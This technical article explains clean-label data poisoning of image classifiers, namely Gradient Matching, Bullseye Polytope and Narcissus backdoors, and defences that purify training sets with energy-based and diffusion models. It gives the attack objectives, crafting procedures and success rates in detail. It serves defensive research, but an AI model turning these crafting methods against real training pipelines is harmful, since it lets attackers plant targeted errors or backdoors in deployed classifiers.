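# Purifying Training Data with Energy-Based and Diffusion Models to Defend Against Clean-Label Poisoning

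## What clean-label poisoning does and what a purifier must achieve

In data poisoning, an attacker changes how a machine-learning model behaves by placing altered examples in its training set, without touching the model itself. Image classifiers are vulnerable because their builders gather pictures from sources they do not control. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) names open datasets, web scraping and outside vendors as points of entry. The attacker does not need to control much of the data. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration by Nicholas Carlini and others that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale image dataset, by buying expired domains that it still listed.

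In clean-label poisoning, an attacker changes the pixels of some training images very slightly and keeps their correct labels, so that a model trained on them errs in a way the attacker wants. The simplest poisons carry wrong labels, which a person can notice by looking at the images, but clean-label poisons have no such mistake to notice. In a targeted attack, the model misclassifies one chosen, unaltered test image. In a backdoor attack, the model outputs a chosen class whenever someone adds a particular pattern, the trigger, to a test image. Indiscriminate poisoning instead perturbs all or most of the training set so that the model fails on ordinary images.

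Purification is a defence against such attacks. Before training, the defender passes every image through a generative model, a network that has learned what natural images look like, to try to remove the perturbation while preserving the rest of the image.

### The attacker's problem

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. In the standard test case the attacker alters 500 of them, which is 1% of the set and a tenth of one class. The attacker can change each colour value of a pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, about 3%, a limit called the perturbation bound and written ε.

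*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies images of luggage. An attacker wants it to pass one particular bag as safe and can modify a small part of the training set. Human checkers look over the images, find nothing odd and label them correctly. After training, the system passes its validation tests and goes into service. It works properly until that bag arrives, then wrongly classifies it as safe.

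The difficulty for the attacker is that the perturbations act only through the victim's training. The attacker has to choose them so that the victim, by training honestly on the altered images, ends up with a model that makes the desired error. One optimisation problem therefore sits inside another:

$$\min_{\delta,\rho}\ \sum_{x\in\Pi}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\rho;\,\theta(\delta)),\,y^{\mathrm{adv}}\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta(\delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

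The right-hand part is the victim's ordinary training, which finds the weights θ of the classifier F that minimise the loss 𝓛 on all N training images with their correct labels yᵢ. The perturbation δᵢ is zero for every image except the 500 poisons, and never exceeds ε. The left-hand part is the attacker's aim, which is to make the trained classifier's loss low on the test images in Π when it is measured against the adversarial label y^adv. In a targeted attack, Π holds a single image and ρ is zero. In a backdoor attack, ρ is the trigger.

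Solving this exactly would require differentiating through the victim's whole training run, which is infeasible for a deep network. MetaPoison, an attack from 2020, instead simulated a few training steps across 24 models. Geiping and colleagues put the computation this took at the equivalent of 8,893 passes through the training data. Later attacks use approximations that need less computation.

### Three ways to craft the poisons

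Gradient Matching, the attack that *Witches' Brew* introduced, starts from the fact that networks learn by following gradients, the directions in which a change of weights lowers the loss. If the attacker could simply insert the target image with the wrong label, training would follow the gradient of that example and learn the error. Clean-label rules forbid this, so the attacker makes the poisons imitate that gradient. Let g_target be the gradient of the loss on the target image with its adversarial label, and g_poison the summed gradient of the poisons with their correct labels. The attacker minimises

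$$1-\frac{\langle g_{\mathrm{target}},\,g_{\mathrm{poison}}\rangle}{\lVert g_{\mathrm{target}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\mathrm{poison}}\rVert}$$

which is smallest when the two point the same way. The procedure takes one network already trained on clean data and keeps its weights fixed. The attacker picks training images from the class into which the target should fall, adjusts their perturbations for 250 steps, clips them to the bound after each step, and repeats the process from eight random starts, keeping the best result.

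Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, every step of ordinary training also lowers the attacker's loss. The attack enforces alignment at only one setting of the weights, so whether it lasts through a fresh training run has to be tested. In their measurements on ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but turned negative after the early phase of training on clean data.

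One of their side experiments shows that randomly altering images protects less well once the attacker can optimise through the alterations. Victims usually crop, shift and flip training images at random, and with ε at 16/255 this alone cut the attack's success from 100% to 32.5%. When the attacker applied the same random changes while crafting the poisons, success rose back to 91%.

Bullseye Polytope works in a different setting, transfer learning, in which the victim takes a network someone else has trained and adapts it to a new task with a small dataset. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and in the simplest case the victim trains only a linear classifier on top of them. Earlier attackers had noticed a geometrical fact about linear classifiers: one that assigns several points to a class also assigns every point lying between them to that class. It is therefore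 enough to surround the target with poisons in feature space. An attack called Convex Polytope did this, but it stopped as soon as the target was inside, so the target tended to sit near the edge, where a slightly different network might leave it outside. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, place it at the centre by minimising

$$\frac{\big\lVert\phi(x_t)-\tfrac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\phi(x_p^{(j)})\big\rVert^{2}}{\lVert\phi(x_t)\rVert^{2}}$$

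averaged over several substitute networks φ. Here x_t is the target and the k images x_p are the poisons, each weighted equally. Fixing the weights also removed the slowest part of the computation. Convex Polytope needed about 17 hours on a graphics processor to make five poisons, and the new attack was roughly eleven to twelve times faster.

The method depends on the feature space staying roughly the same. When the victim trains a network from random weights, the features form anew, which can make the attack fail. In a benchmark that Aghakhani and colleagues report, it succeeded less than 3% of the time on CIFAR-10 but 44% of the time on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

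Narcissus is a backdoor attack, and it had to overcome an obstacle peculiar to clean labels. If an attacker stamps an arbitrary pattern on pictures of birds that already carry the label "bird", the model can learn the class from the birds and ignore the pattern. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, found that this naive approach needed poison in about 70% of the target class. Their remedy was to compute a trigger that is itself a strong sign of the class. The attacker needs images from the target class, plus public images of a generally similar kind that need not share any class with the victim's data. The attacker trains a stand-in model on the public images, tunes it for five passes on the target class, and then searches for one perturbation that makes the stand-in more confident about every target-class image at once:

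$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{x\in D_t}\mathcal{L}\big(F_{\mathrm{sur}}(x+\delta),\,t\big)$$

where D_t holds the images of target class t and F_sur is the stand-in. The attacker adds this pattern to some target-class training images and later to any test image that should land in the class. Because the pattern points towards the inside of the class and depends little on where the other classes lie, it carries over well to victims with different architectures and data.

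Zeng and colleagues argued from this that the trigger contains features as persistent as the natural features of the class, so any attempt to remove it would harm the model's accuracy before it removed the trigger. They based this argument on the defences of 2022, such as pruning a trained network or reversing the backdoor in it. Only experiments can show whether it also holds for purification, where a generative model rewrites the images.

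### How often undefended attacks succeed

The main measure is the poison success rate. For targeted attacks, it is the share of target images that the model misclassifies as the attacker intended. Each poisoned dataset has one target, so each training run gives one success or failure, and estimating the rate takes many runs. For backdoors, it is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Even a perfect defence would leave this rate slightly above zero, because models sometimes confuse classes without any poisoning. In the original Narcissus experiments, a CIFAR-10 model trained on clean data classified 0.44% of triggered images as the target class.

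In *PureGen*, Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024) measured how poisoning affects undefended models. They used 100 ready-made Gradient Matching datasets and generated Narcissus triggers for each of the ten classes. Both attacks used 500 poisons and an ε of 8/255. They trained the victim models from scratch. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Attack | Victim network | Poison success | Worst class | Clean accuracy |
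|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Matching | ResNet-18 | 44% | – | 94.8% |
| Gradient Matching | MobileNetV2 | 20% | – | 93.9% |
| Gradient Matching | DenseNet-121 | 14% | – | 95.3% |
| Narcissus | ResNet-18 | 44% | 94% | 94.9% |
| Narcissus | MobileNetV2 | 33% | 74% | 93.9% |
| Narcissus | DenseNet-121 | 47% | 92% | 95.3% |

The two 44% figures for ResNet-18 measure different things. For Gradient Matching, 44 of 100 attackers got their one target image misclassified. For Narcissus, 44% is an average over classes with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, so some classes were hardly affected and one was almost entirely under the attacker's control. The attacker chooses the class, so the worst case matters at least as much as the average. Gradient Matching rates are probably lower on the other two networks because Geiping and colleagues crafted most of their benchmark poisons on a ResNet-18.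 They found that poisons transferred unevenly to other architectures unless crafted on a mixture of networks.

These Narcissus figures also come from a milder attack than the original. Zeng and colleagues allowed perturbations of 16/255 and tripled the trigger's strength at test time, reasoning that test inputs get less scrutiny than training data. They reached 97% success on CIFAR-10 with only 25 poisoned images. Bhat and colleagues halved the bound to 8/255 and left the trigger at its training strength, to match an existing benchmark. A Narcissus success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the perturbation bound and the trigger's strength at test time.

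*PureGen* tests Bullseye Polytope only under transfer learning, where the attack is far more effective. When 10% of a 500-image dataset was poisoned and the victim kept a ResNet-18's features fixed, the attack succeeded on about 94% of targets, even though the attacker had no access to the victim's model. When the victim retrained the whole network, the rate was 46%.

### Why accuracy checks and human inspectors miss the attack

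Accuracy in the table stays near 95% for ResNet-18, about what the network achieves on clean data. A targeted attack changes the answer for one image, so it doesn't show up in a test set of ten thousand others. A backdoor can affect any number of images, but only ones that carry the trigger, and clean test data contains none. Han and colleagues also note that under both kinds of attack, the model looks normal when overall accuracy is monitored.

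A more careful victim might compare accuracy class by class. Some clean-label backdoors show up in this comparison because they need so many poisons that accuracy on the target class drops. Narcissus needs few poisons, and in the original experiments accuracy on its target class was 94.1% under attack and 93.6% without it.

The remaining option is to inspect the images by eye. The best evidence comes from *META-SIFT*, in which Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) hired 48 professional inspectors from three data-labelling companies. The researchers prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 10% of each set with a different attack. Three inspectors examined each set, and no inspector saw more than one. They saw each image with its label and had to decide whether the image was clean and matched the label.

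The professional inspectors caught about 92% of images in which only the label had been changed, but they missed over 86% of the poisons in attacks that altered only the images. Flagging a tenth of the images at random would miss about 90%, so the inspectors did barely better than chance on these attacks. Across the study, they also flagged about 9% of the clean images as poisoned. Han and colleagues still relied on this result in 2026 to argue that quick visual screening cannot verify training data.

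The study covered only CIFAR-10, whose images are so small that even clean ones look blurred, and people might do better at higher resolution. The image-only attacks were all backdoors, so the study did not directly test Gradient Matching or Bullseye Polytope. However, the Narcissus version with the standard trigger used a bound of 16/255, twice the bound in the standard test case, and smaller changes are unlikely to be easier for people to see.

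### What a purifier has to do

A defender who cannot tell which images are poisoned can purify all of them. A purifier is a generative model, together with a procedure for running it, that replaces each training pair (x, y) with (Ψ(x), y), where Ψ(x) is a cleaned version of the image x and the label y is unchanged. Ψ is random, so running it twice on the same image gives slightly different results. Bhat and colleagues use a single draw per image, which they justify by the low variance of the draws. They call the alternative, averaging a classifier's output over many draws, computationally infeasible. The defender therefore purifies the dataset once and then trains an ordinary classifier on it as usual.

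Purification could work because the bound that hides the perturbation also keeps it weak. A process that disturbs each image by more than 8/255 and then makes it look natural again has a fair chance of destroying a pattern that depends on precise pixel values, and is much less likely to destroy the shape of a horse or a lorry.

According to Han and colleagues, whose own defence removes suspicious images, cleaning a poisoned training set should make the attack fail, keep accuracy close to that of a model trained on the original clean data, and lose few images. A purifier meets the last requirement automatically because it discards nothing, but it reduces image quality. A low poison success rate must therefore be judged alongside clean accuracy. Replacing every image with grey would stop any attack but leave nothing to learn, while returning every image unchanged would preserve accuracy but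 leave the poison in place. Purification can also reduce accuracy when there was no attack. This loss is measured using no-attack accuracy, which is the clean accuracy after purifying an unpoisoned training set.

The defence should also work without knowledge of the attack. The defender has the training set and its labels, but does not know how many images are poisoned or which ones, what the target or trigger is, how large the perturbations are, or which method produced them. In practice, the defender may know something about the perturbation size, since Bhat and colleagues describe choosing the number of purification steps for a given ε. The defender needs a generative model, but not a set of images verified as clean, which many other defences require. For the CIFAR-10 experiments, Bhat and colleagues trained their model on 70,000 images derived from ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection,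 so that the purifier never saw the images under attack. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, used an existing model.

Finally, a purifier should leave classifier training unchanged. Defences that alter the training procedure can greatly reduce accuracy. Geiping and colleagues tried differentially private training, which adds noise to the gradients to limit each example's influence, and found that reducing poison success below 15% lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A purifier runs before training, so the same cleaned dataset can be used to train any network with any recipe.

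Researchers had already used energy-based and diffusion models to clean images at test time, which is a different task from cleaning training data. At test time, the model is already trained and the attacker perturbs the input it is about to classify. The purifier must process every query for as long as the system runs, and must clean each image well enough for the model to classify it correctly. A purifier for training data runs once, before training. The poisons also act jointly, through the sum of their effects on the weights, so a purifier might defeat them by weakening each one without completely removing any.

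Other aspects of the training-time task are harder. Test images are not purified, so a backdoor trigger reaches the classifier intact, and the defence holds only if the classifier never learned to respond to it. The classifier must also recognise raw images after training on purified ones. If purification adds artefacts to the training images, or smooths away detail that real photographs have, accuracy falls even when the training data contained no poison.

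## Cleaning images with an energy-based model and Langevin dynamics

An energy-based model (EBM) is a neural network that takes an image and returns a number called the image's energy. Training lowers the energy of images like those in the training data and raises it for others. To purify an image, the defender uses Langevin dynamics, which changes the image in many small steps. Each step moves the image slightly towards lower energy and adds a little random noise. With the right settings, the steps destroy the attacker's perturbation before they damage the content of the picture.

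### Energy as an unnormalised probability

A CIFAR-10 image x is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Let G_θ(x) be its energy, where θ stands for the weights of the network. The model turns energies into a probability density:

$$p_\theta(x)=\frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\exp(-G_\theta(x))\,q(x),\qquad Z(\theta)=\int \exp(-G_\theta(x))\,q(x)\,dx$$

Here q is a fixed reference distribution, often uniform or standard normal, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If q is uniform, lowering an image's energy by 1 makes it about 2.7 times as probable.

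Nobody can compute Z, because the integral runs over every possible image. The method works anyway, since it uses only quantities that do not require Z. In the ratio of two images' probabilities, Z cancels. Purification needs the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the image,

$$\nabla_x\log p_\theta(x)=-\nabla_x G_\theta(x)+\nabla_x\log q(x)$$

and Z drops out here because it is the same for every image. With a uniform q the last term is zero too, so the direction of rising probability is simply the direction of falling energy. Z does depend on the weights, so it matters in training, but only through its gradient, which the defender can estimate from samples.

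### The training rule

Training looks for the weights that make real images as probable as possible. This means minimising the average negative log-probability of the data:

$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{data}}[\log p_\theta(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{data}}[G_\theta(x)]+\log Z(\theta)+\text{const}$$

The gradient of the first term is straightforward. For the second, differentiating under the integral gives

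$$\nabla_\theta\log Z(\theta)=\frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\int-\nabla_\theta G_\theta(x)\,\exp(-G_\theta(x))\,q(x)\,dx=-\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\nabla_\theta G_\theta(x)]$$

which is an average over images drawn from the model itself. Gradient descent with learning rate η therefore changes the weights as follows:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{data}}[\nabla_\theta G_\theta(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\nabla_\theta G_\theta(x)]\Big)$$

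The first average lowers the energy of real images, and the second raises the energy of images to which the model currently assigns high probability. Without the second, the network could lower the energy of every image and learn nothing. Once the model's samples resemble the data, the two averages match and the weights stop changing. The equations in the appendix of *PureGen* add the bracketed term instead of subtracting it, which would push the energies the wrong way, but the pseudocode there has the correct sign.

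### The training algorithm

The second average is the hard part, because it needs samples from the model. Langevin dynamics can produce them, but running a long chain of steps from scratch at every weight update would take far too much computation. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, used a persistent image bank to avoid this, following earlier work by Erik Nijkamp and others. The bank holds as many images as the training set and starts out as uniform noise. Each of the 150,000 updates then goes through four steps:

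1. Draw a batch of real images and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02.
2. Draw a batch of images from the bank and run 100 Langevin steps on them, using the current network.
3. Put the altered images back in the bank.
4. Compute the average weight gradient of the energy on each batch, and move the weights against the difference.

An image drawn late in training has already been through many rounds of 100 steps, so it comes from a long chain even though each update runs only 100 steps. This works because one update changes the network very little. The noise added to the real images presumably smooths the data. Digital images take only 256 values per colour, and without the noise a network might make the energy extremely steep around those exact values.

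Hill and colleagues found that an EBM's usefulness for purification depends on the optimiser used to train it. EBMs tend to learn to produce realistic images in short chains but oversaturated ones in long chains, which Nijkamp and colleagues called non-convergent learning. Hill and colleagues could not avoid this with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. But Adam was good at reaching realistic short-chain images, so they used it for the first 50,000 updates and then switched to plain stochastic gradient descent with a low learning rate. During the second phase, the long chains gradually came to produce images like those from the short chains. Training this way took a fifth of the computation of the earlier method. When they trained the same network with Adam throughout, long chains produced oversaturated images that an ordinary classifier could not label accurately.

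*PureEBM* (Pooladzandi, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of model to poisoned training data. Its algorithm keeps the image bank, the 100 steps and the 150,000 updates, but uses plain gradient descent from the start.

### The purification algorithm

Once the EBM is ready, its weights stay fixed and only the images change. The defender takes each training image as the starting point x₀ and repeats one update T times:

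$$x_{t+1}=x_t-dt\,\nabla_x G_\theta(x_t)+\sqrt{2\,dt}\;\varepsilon_t$$

where dt is the step size and ε_t is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 for every pixel value. The final image replaces the original, and the procedure uses neither the label nor the classifier.

Hill and colleagues write the step size as τ²/2 and the noise as τ, with τ = 0.01, which is the same update with dt = 0.00005. On pixels scaled from 0 to 1, each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the range. Over 150 steps, this noise alone would add up to a standard deviation of about 12%, roughly four times the usual perturbation bound of 8/255. The gradient counteracts the noise by pulling the image back towards low energy. The two need to be balanced. In Hill and colleagues' experiments, too little noise gave oversaturated images and too much gave grainy ones, and only a narrow range of noise levels in between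 gave realistic images.

Pooladzandi and colleagues also tune a temperature, which they set to 0.0001 in the standard case but omit from their printed update rule. In models of this kind, a temperature normally divides the energy, so a low value strengthens the gradient relative to the noise. Anyone reimplementing the method needs the temperature as well as the number of steps.

### Why the chain should be neither short nor endless

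In theory, Langevin dynamics with small steps converges to the model's distribution from any starting point. After an infinitely long chain, the final image would not depend on the first, so no trace of the poison or the original class would remain. A picture labelled "horse" might turn into a lorry and still be labelled "horse".

The energy landscape has many basins, and a chain of practical length mostly explores the one where it starts, because crossing into another takes much longer. Hill and colleagues based their defence on this behaviour, which is called metastability. Movement within a basin changes the details of an image, including the attacker's perturbation, but preserves the features that define the basin. Pooladzandi and colleagues give the example of a picture of a horse that an attacker has perturbed so that a classifier labels it a dog. The perturbation is too small to move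 the picture out of the region of horses, so the Langevin steps replace its dog-like details with details more typical of horses. The result is a plausible horse, though not exactly the original.

The argument requires the basins to match the classes, but training does not enforce this because the EBM never sees a label. The evidence for the match is empirical. Hill and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier labelled 84% of clean test images correctly after 1,500 steps, down from 95% before purification. Most images had therefore stayed within their class, but a noticeable minority had either left it or lost details the classifier needed.

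Pooladzandi and colleagues use chains of 100 to 1,000 steps, which they call mid-run. A poisoned image first moves closer to its clean original, then away from it as the steps start to degrade genuine detail.

The chain also has to start from a real image. When Pooladzandi and colleagues started from random noise, the outputs had low energy but were unrecognizable, even after 50,000 steps. Low energy is therefore not enough to make an image natural, and the theoretical guarantee for infinitely long chains has little practical value. Purification relies on the shape of the energy landscape near real photographs.

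### The energy gap between clean and poisoned images

If purification works by lowering the energy of poisoned images, they should start with higher energies than clean ones. Bhat and colleagues and Pooladzandi and colleagues both show histograms in which poisoned images have clearly higher energies than clean images, and purification brings them down into the clean range. Neither paper quantifies the gap, which matters only relative to the spread within each group. Absolute energies mean little because adding a constant to every energy leaves the model unchanged. Hill and colleagues had seen a weaker effect in images perturbed at test time, whose energy was only "marginally higher" than that of natural images.

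One experiment suggests that the energy gap between poisoned and clean images is not essential to purification. Pooladzandi and colleagues trained an EBM on a version of CIFAR-10 in which every image carried the Narcissus trigger for its class. This model gave poisoned images energies much closer to those of clean images, but it still purified poisoned training sets almost as well as a model trained on clean data. Moving downhill in energy therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The random noise probably contributes too, since it disturbs any weak pattern whether or not the EBM assigns it high energy.

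### A toy calculation

A one-dimensional example shows which perturbations the steps remove quickly. Suppose that natural images vary along some direction with variance s². The matching energy is G(x) = x²/(2s²), its gradient is x/s², and the Langevin update becomes

$$x_{t+1}=\Big(1-\frac{dt}{s^2}\Big)x_t+\sqrt{2\,dt}\;\varepsilon_t$$

Now run two chains with the same noise, one from a clean value and one from that value plus a perturbation δ. The noise cancels when one chain is subtracted from the other, so after T steps the difference is

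$$d_T=\Big(1-\frac{dt}{s^2}\Big)^{T}\delta$$

With dt = 0.01, the share of the perturbation that remains depends heavily on s²:

| Variance s² of natural images | Left after 150 steps | Left after 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00001% | practically nothing |
| 1 | 22% | 0.00003% |
| 10 | 86% | 22% |

Over 150 steps, a perturbation shrinks to about a ten-millionth of its size in the first row but hardly changes in the last. The transition occurs where s² is about equal to T × dt, which is 1.5 for 150 steps.

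Natural photographs differ greatly in overall brightness and in the colour of large areas, but much less in the fine grain from one pixel to the next. A purifier should therefore remove fine-grained noise quickly, while a perturbation that looks like an ordinary difference between photographs should last much longer. Running the chain for longer does not solve the problem, because it shrinks the image's own value along the same direction by the same factor as the perturbation. This gives some support to Zeng and colleagues' argument that the Narcissus trigger is hard to remove because it consists of features typical of its class.

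The added noise helps hide what remains of the poison, but it is less effective against a backdoor. With s² = 10, the noise left in the image after 150 steps has a standard deviation of 1.6, which can easily mask a small remainder in any single image. But a backdoor attacker puts the same trigger into hundreds of images. Averaging 500 of them reduces the noise about 22-fold without weakening what remains of the trigger, and a network trained on all 500 can learn such a pattern.

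The toy example doesn't apply to energy landscapes with more than one basin. It has only one basin, so it can't show whether an image keeps its class. In one dimension, each step multiplies the difference between two nearby chains by 1 − dt × G″(x), where G″ is the curvature of the energy. The chains in the toy example always approach each other because the curvature is positive everywhere. On a ridge between basins, the curvature is negative, so the factor exceeds 1 and the chains move apart.

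Hill and colleagues measured whether small differences between two chains shrink or grow in a trained model, using the maximal Lyapunov exponent, which is the average exponential rate at which a tiny difference grows. At the noise level used for purification it was slightly positive, so chains that share their noise eventually separate. Pooladzandi and colleagues found the same exponent for clean and poisoned images. Over a long chain, then, the steps scramble the perturbation instead of shrinking it to nothing as in the toy example, and the final difference between the two images no longer resembles the attacker's pattern. Hill and colleagues add that this behaviour does not seem to emerge in short chains, so it is unclear whether shrinking or scrambling matters more over 150 steps. The toy example's step size is also 200 times that of Hill and colleagues, so its step counts do not indicate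 how many steps real images need.

### From test-time to training-time purification

Langevin purification began as a test-time defence. By 2020, two groups had tried it with EBMs, but they used about ten steps and gained little protection. Hill and colleagues lengthened the chain to 1,500 steps and trained the EBM so that chains of this length still produced realistic images. They tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, which cut an undefended classifier's accuracy from 95% to zero. With purification, accuracy was 79% against an attacker who ignored the purifier and 55% against one who took it into account. Chains of up to 100 steps gave almost no protection, and the benefit levelled off at around 2,000 steps.

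The defense added computation to every query. To get a stable answer, Hill and colleagues purified 150 copies of each image and averaged the classifier's outputs. On their graphics card, 1,500 Langevin steps took 13 seconds for a batch of 100 images, so purifying the 150 copies needed to classify one image would take about 20 seconds.

Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, considered such long chains impractical and also objected to the way the model was trained. Maximum-likelihood training fits the energy, but purification uses only the gradient of the energy, and a network can fit the first well and the second badly. They therefore trained a network s_θ to output the gradient of the log-probability directly. This quantity is called the score, and with a uniform q it equals −∇G. The training method, denoising score matching, adds Gaussian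 noise of standard deviation σ to a clean image x and teaches the network to undo it. If x̃ is the noisy image, the network minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{2\sigma^4}\big\lVert\tilde{x}+\sigma^2 s_\theta(\tilde{x})-x\big\rVert^2\right]$$

over a range of noise levels. This needs no Langevin sampling and no image bank.

To purify an image, Yoon and colleagues first add noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, about eight times the perturbation bound, and then follow the score for a few steps without adding more noise. They average the classifier's output over ten such runs. Accuracy was 86% on clean images and about 70% against attackers who adapted to the purifier, compared with 55% for the method of Hill and colleagues under a similar but not identical attack. Removing the initial noise raised clean accuracy to 91%, but accuracy under an attack that estimates gradients by querying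 the defended classifier many times fell from 81% to 48%.

As *PurSAMERE* (2026) explains, updates that follow the score without noise stop wherever the score is zero. Such a point may be a saddle of the density or an artefact of the network's errors, with no natural image nearby. The paper proposes minimising the expected reconstruction error around the image instead. Langevin dynamics is less exposed to this problem because its noise keeps moving the image.

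Pooladzandi and colleagues returned to Langevin steps when they applied purification to training data in 2024, and they credit Hill and Mitchell with help on the underlying code. Their method avoids extra computation on each query and uses much shorter chains, with 150 steps in the standard case. These chains work even though Hill and colleagues had seen real protection only from about 1,000 steps, probably because poisons act jointly, so weakening each one can be enough. The step counts are not exactly comparable, since the two groups used different networks and described their settings differently.

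*PureEBM* is part of a larger project by mostly the same team. In *PureGen*, Bhat and colleagues use the same EBM method and a diffusion model as purifiers, and test them separately and together.

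## Cleaning images with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove Gaussian noise from images. To purify an image, the defender adds enough noise to disturb the attacker's perturbation, then runs the network to remove the noise. Each step of Langevin dynamics does both, adding a little noise and using the energy gradient to move the image toward lower energy. A diffusion purifier instead adds a large amount of noise at the start, so the defender can calculate how much of the image and of the perturbation remains in the noisy version.

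### Adding noise

Most purifiers build on the model that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) described in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Pixel values run from −1 to 1. The forward process turns a clean image x₀ into noisier and noisier versions, x₁ to x_T:

$$x_t=\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1}+\sqrt{\beta_t}\;\varepsilon_t$$

Here ε_t is the same kind of fresh noise as in the Langevin update, and β_t is a small number that sets the amount of noise at step t. Each step shrinks the image slightly before adding noise, which stops the total variance from growing. Ho and colleagues use 1,000 steps and the standard linear schedule, in which β rises in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.02.

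Nobody has to run these steps one at a time. A sum of independent Gaussian noises is itself Gaussian, so t steps collapse into one formula:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon,\qquad \bar\alpha_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s)$$

After 75 steps of the linear schedule, the image keeps 97% of its original strength and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.25. After 250 steps, the figures are 72% and 0.69. After all 1,000, the image has less than 1% of its original strength.

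Other schedules add noise at a different pace, so a step count means little without its schedule. In *The Devil's Advocate*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023) had to double the number of steps for their purifier, AVATAR, from 100 to 200 when they switched from a linear schedule to a cosine one. ᾱ was about 0.90 in both cases, and it is the value to match when changing schedules.

### Learning to remove it

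To train the network ε_θ, the defender picks a training image, a random level t and some random noise, mixes them with the one-step formula, and adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the noise from the mixture:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\varepsilon}\Big[\big\lVert\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,\;t\big)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

This needs no labels, and none of the sampling chains that make an energy-based model awkward to train. The reverse process then uses the trained network to go from level t to level t − 1:

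$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\Big(x_t-\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\Big)+\sigma_t z$$

The bracket subtracts a small part of the predicted noise. The last term adds a little fresh noise z, usually with σ_t² = β_t, except at the final step. Many different clean images could have produced the same noisy image, and this random term lets the process arrive at one of them instead of a blurred average.

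Dividing the predicted noise by −√(1 − ᾱ_t) gives an estimate of the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability. Yoon and colleagues trained their purifier to output this same gradient. Ho and colleagues point out that the reverse process therefore resembles Langevin dynamics. The main difference is that an energy-based model uses one landscape for all steps, while a diffusion model uses a separate one for each noise level, heavily smoothed in the early steps and detailed in the last.

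### Noising and denoising the training set

The defender then purifies the dataset as follows:

1. Choose a noise level t*, for example 75.
2. Mix each training image with fresh noise, using the one-step formula at level t*.
3. Apply the reverse step t* times, from level t* down to level 1.
4. Store the result with the image's original label.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced the procedure as a test-time defence, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. They described the choice of t* as a trade-off because the noise must be strong enough to obscure small local patterns but weak enough to leave the class recognisable.

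With DiffPure, a classifier correctly labeled about 71% of attacked CIFAR-10 images in the original tests. When later researchers attacked it using more accurate gradients, that figure fell to about 46%, according to Liu and Wei (2025) in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. Neither figure applies to poisoning, where the attacker has to influence the model through a whole training run.

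In 2023, Dolatabadi and colleagues applied the procedure to training data to remove the perturbations from unlearnable examples. Bhat and colleagues used it against targeted attacks and backdoors a year later. Methods in related fields still follow it too. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026), which deals with voice recordings, builds on DiffPure and describes a refinement that sets the noise level for each input based on the size of that input's score.

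The initial noise may not be essential. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) reports better test-time robustness from DiffPure when it skips the forward process and uses only the reverse steps. This is plausible because the reverse steps also add noise. On the linear schedule, the random terms of 75 reverse steps would add up to a standard deviation of 0.25 if nothing removed them, the same as that of the initial noise. However, the experiment used perturbed test images, so it does not establish whether the initial noise is needed to purify poisoned training sets.

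### Many small steps or one prediction

The defender can also skip the chain of reverse steps. The network predicts all the noise in x_t, not just one step's worth, so a single run already gives an estimate of the clean image:

$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

In the full process, each step computes this estimate, moves a short way towards it and adds new noise. The result is a sharp image, but the model has invented some of the detail. The single prediction is faithful but blurry, because training minimises the squared error, which makes the prediction close to an average over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one.

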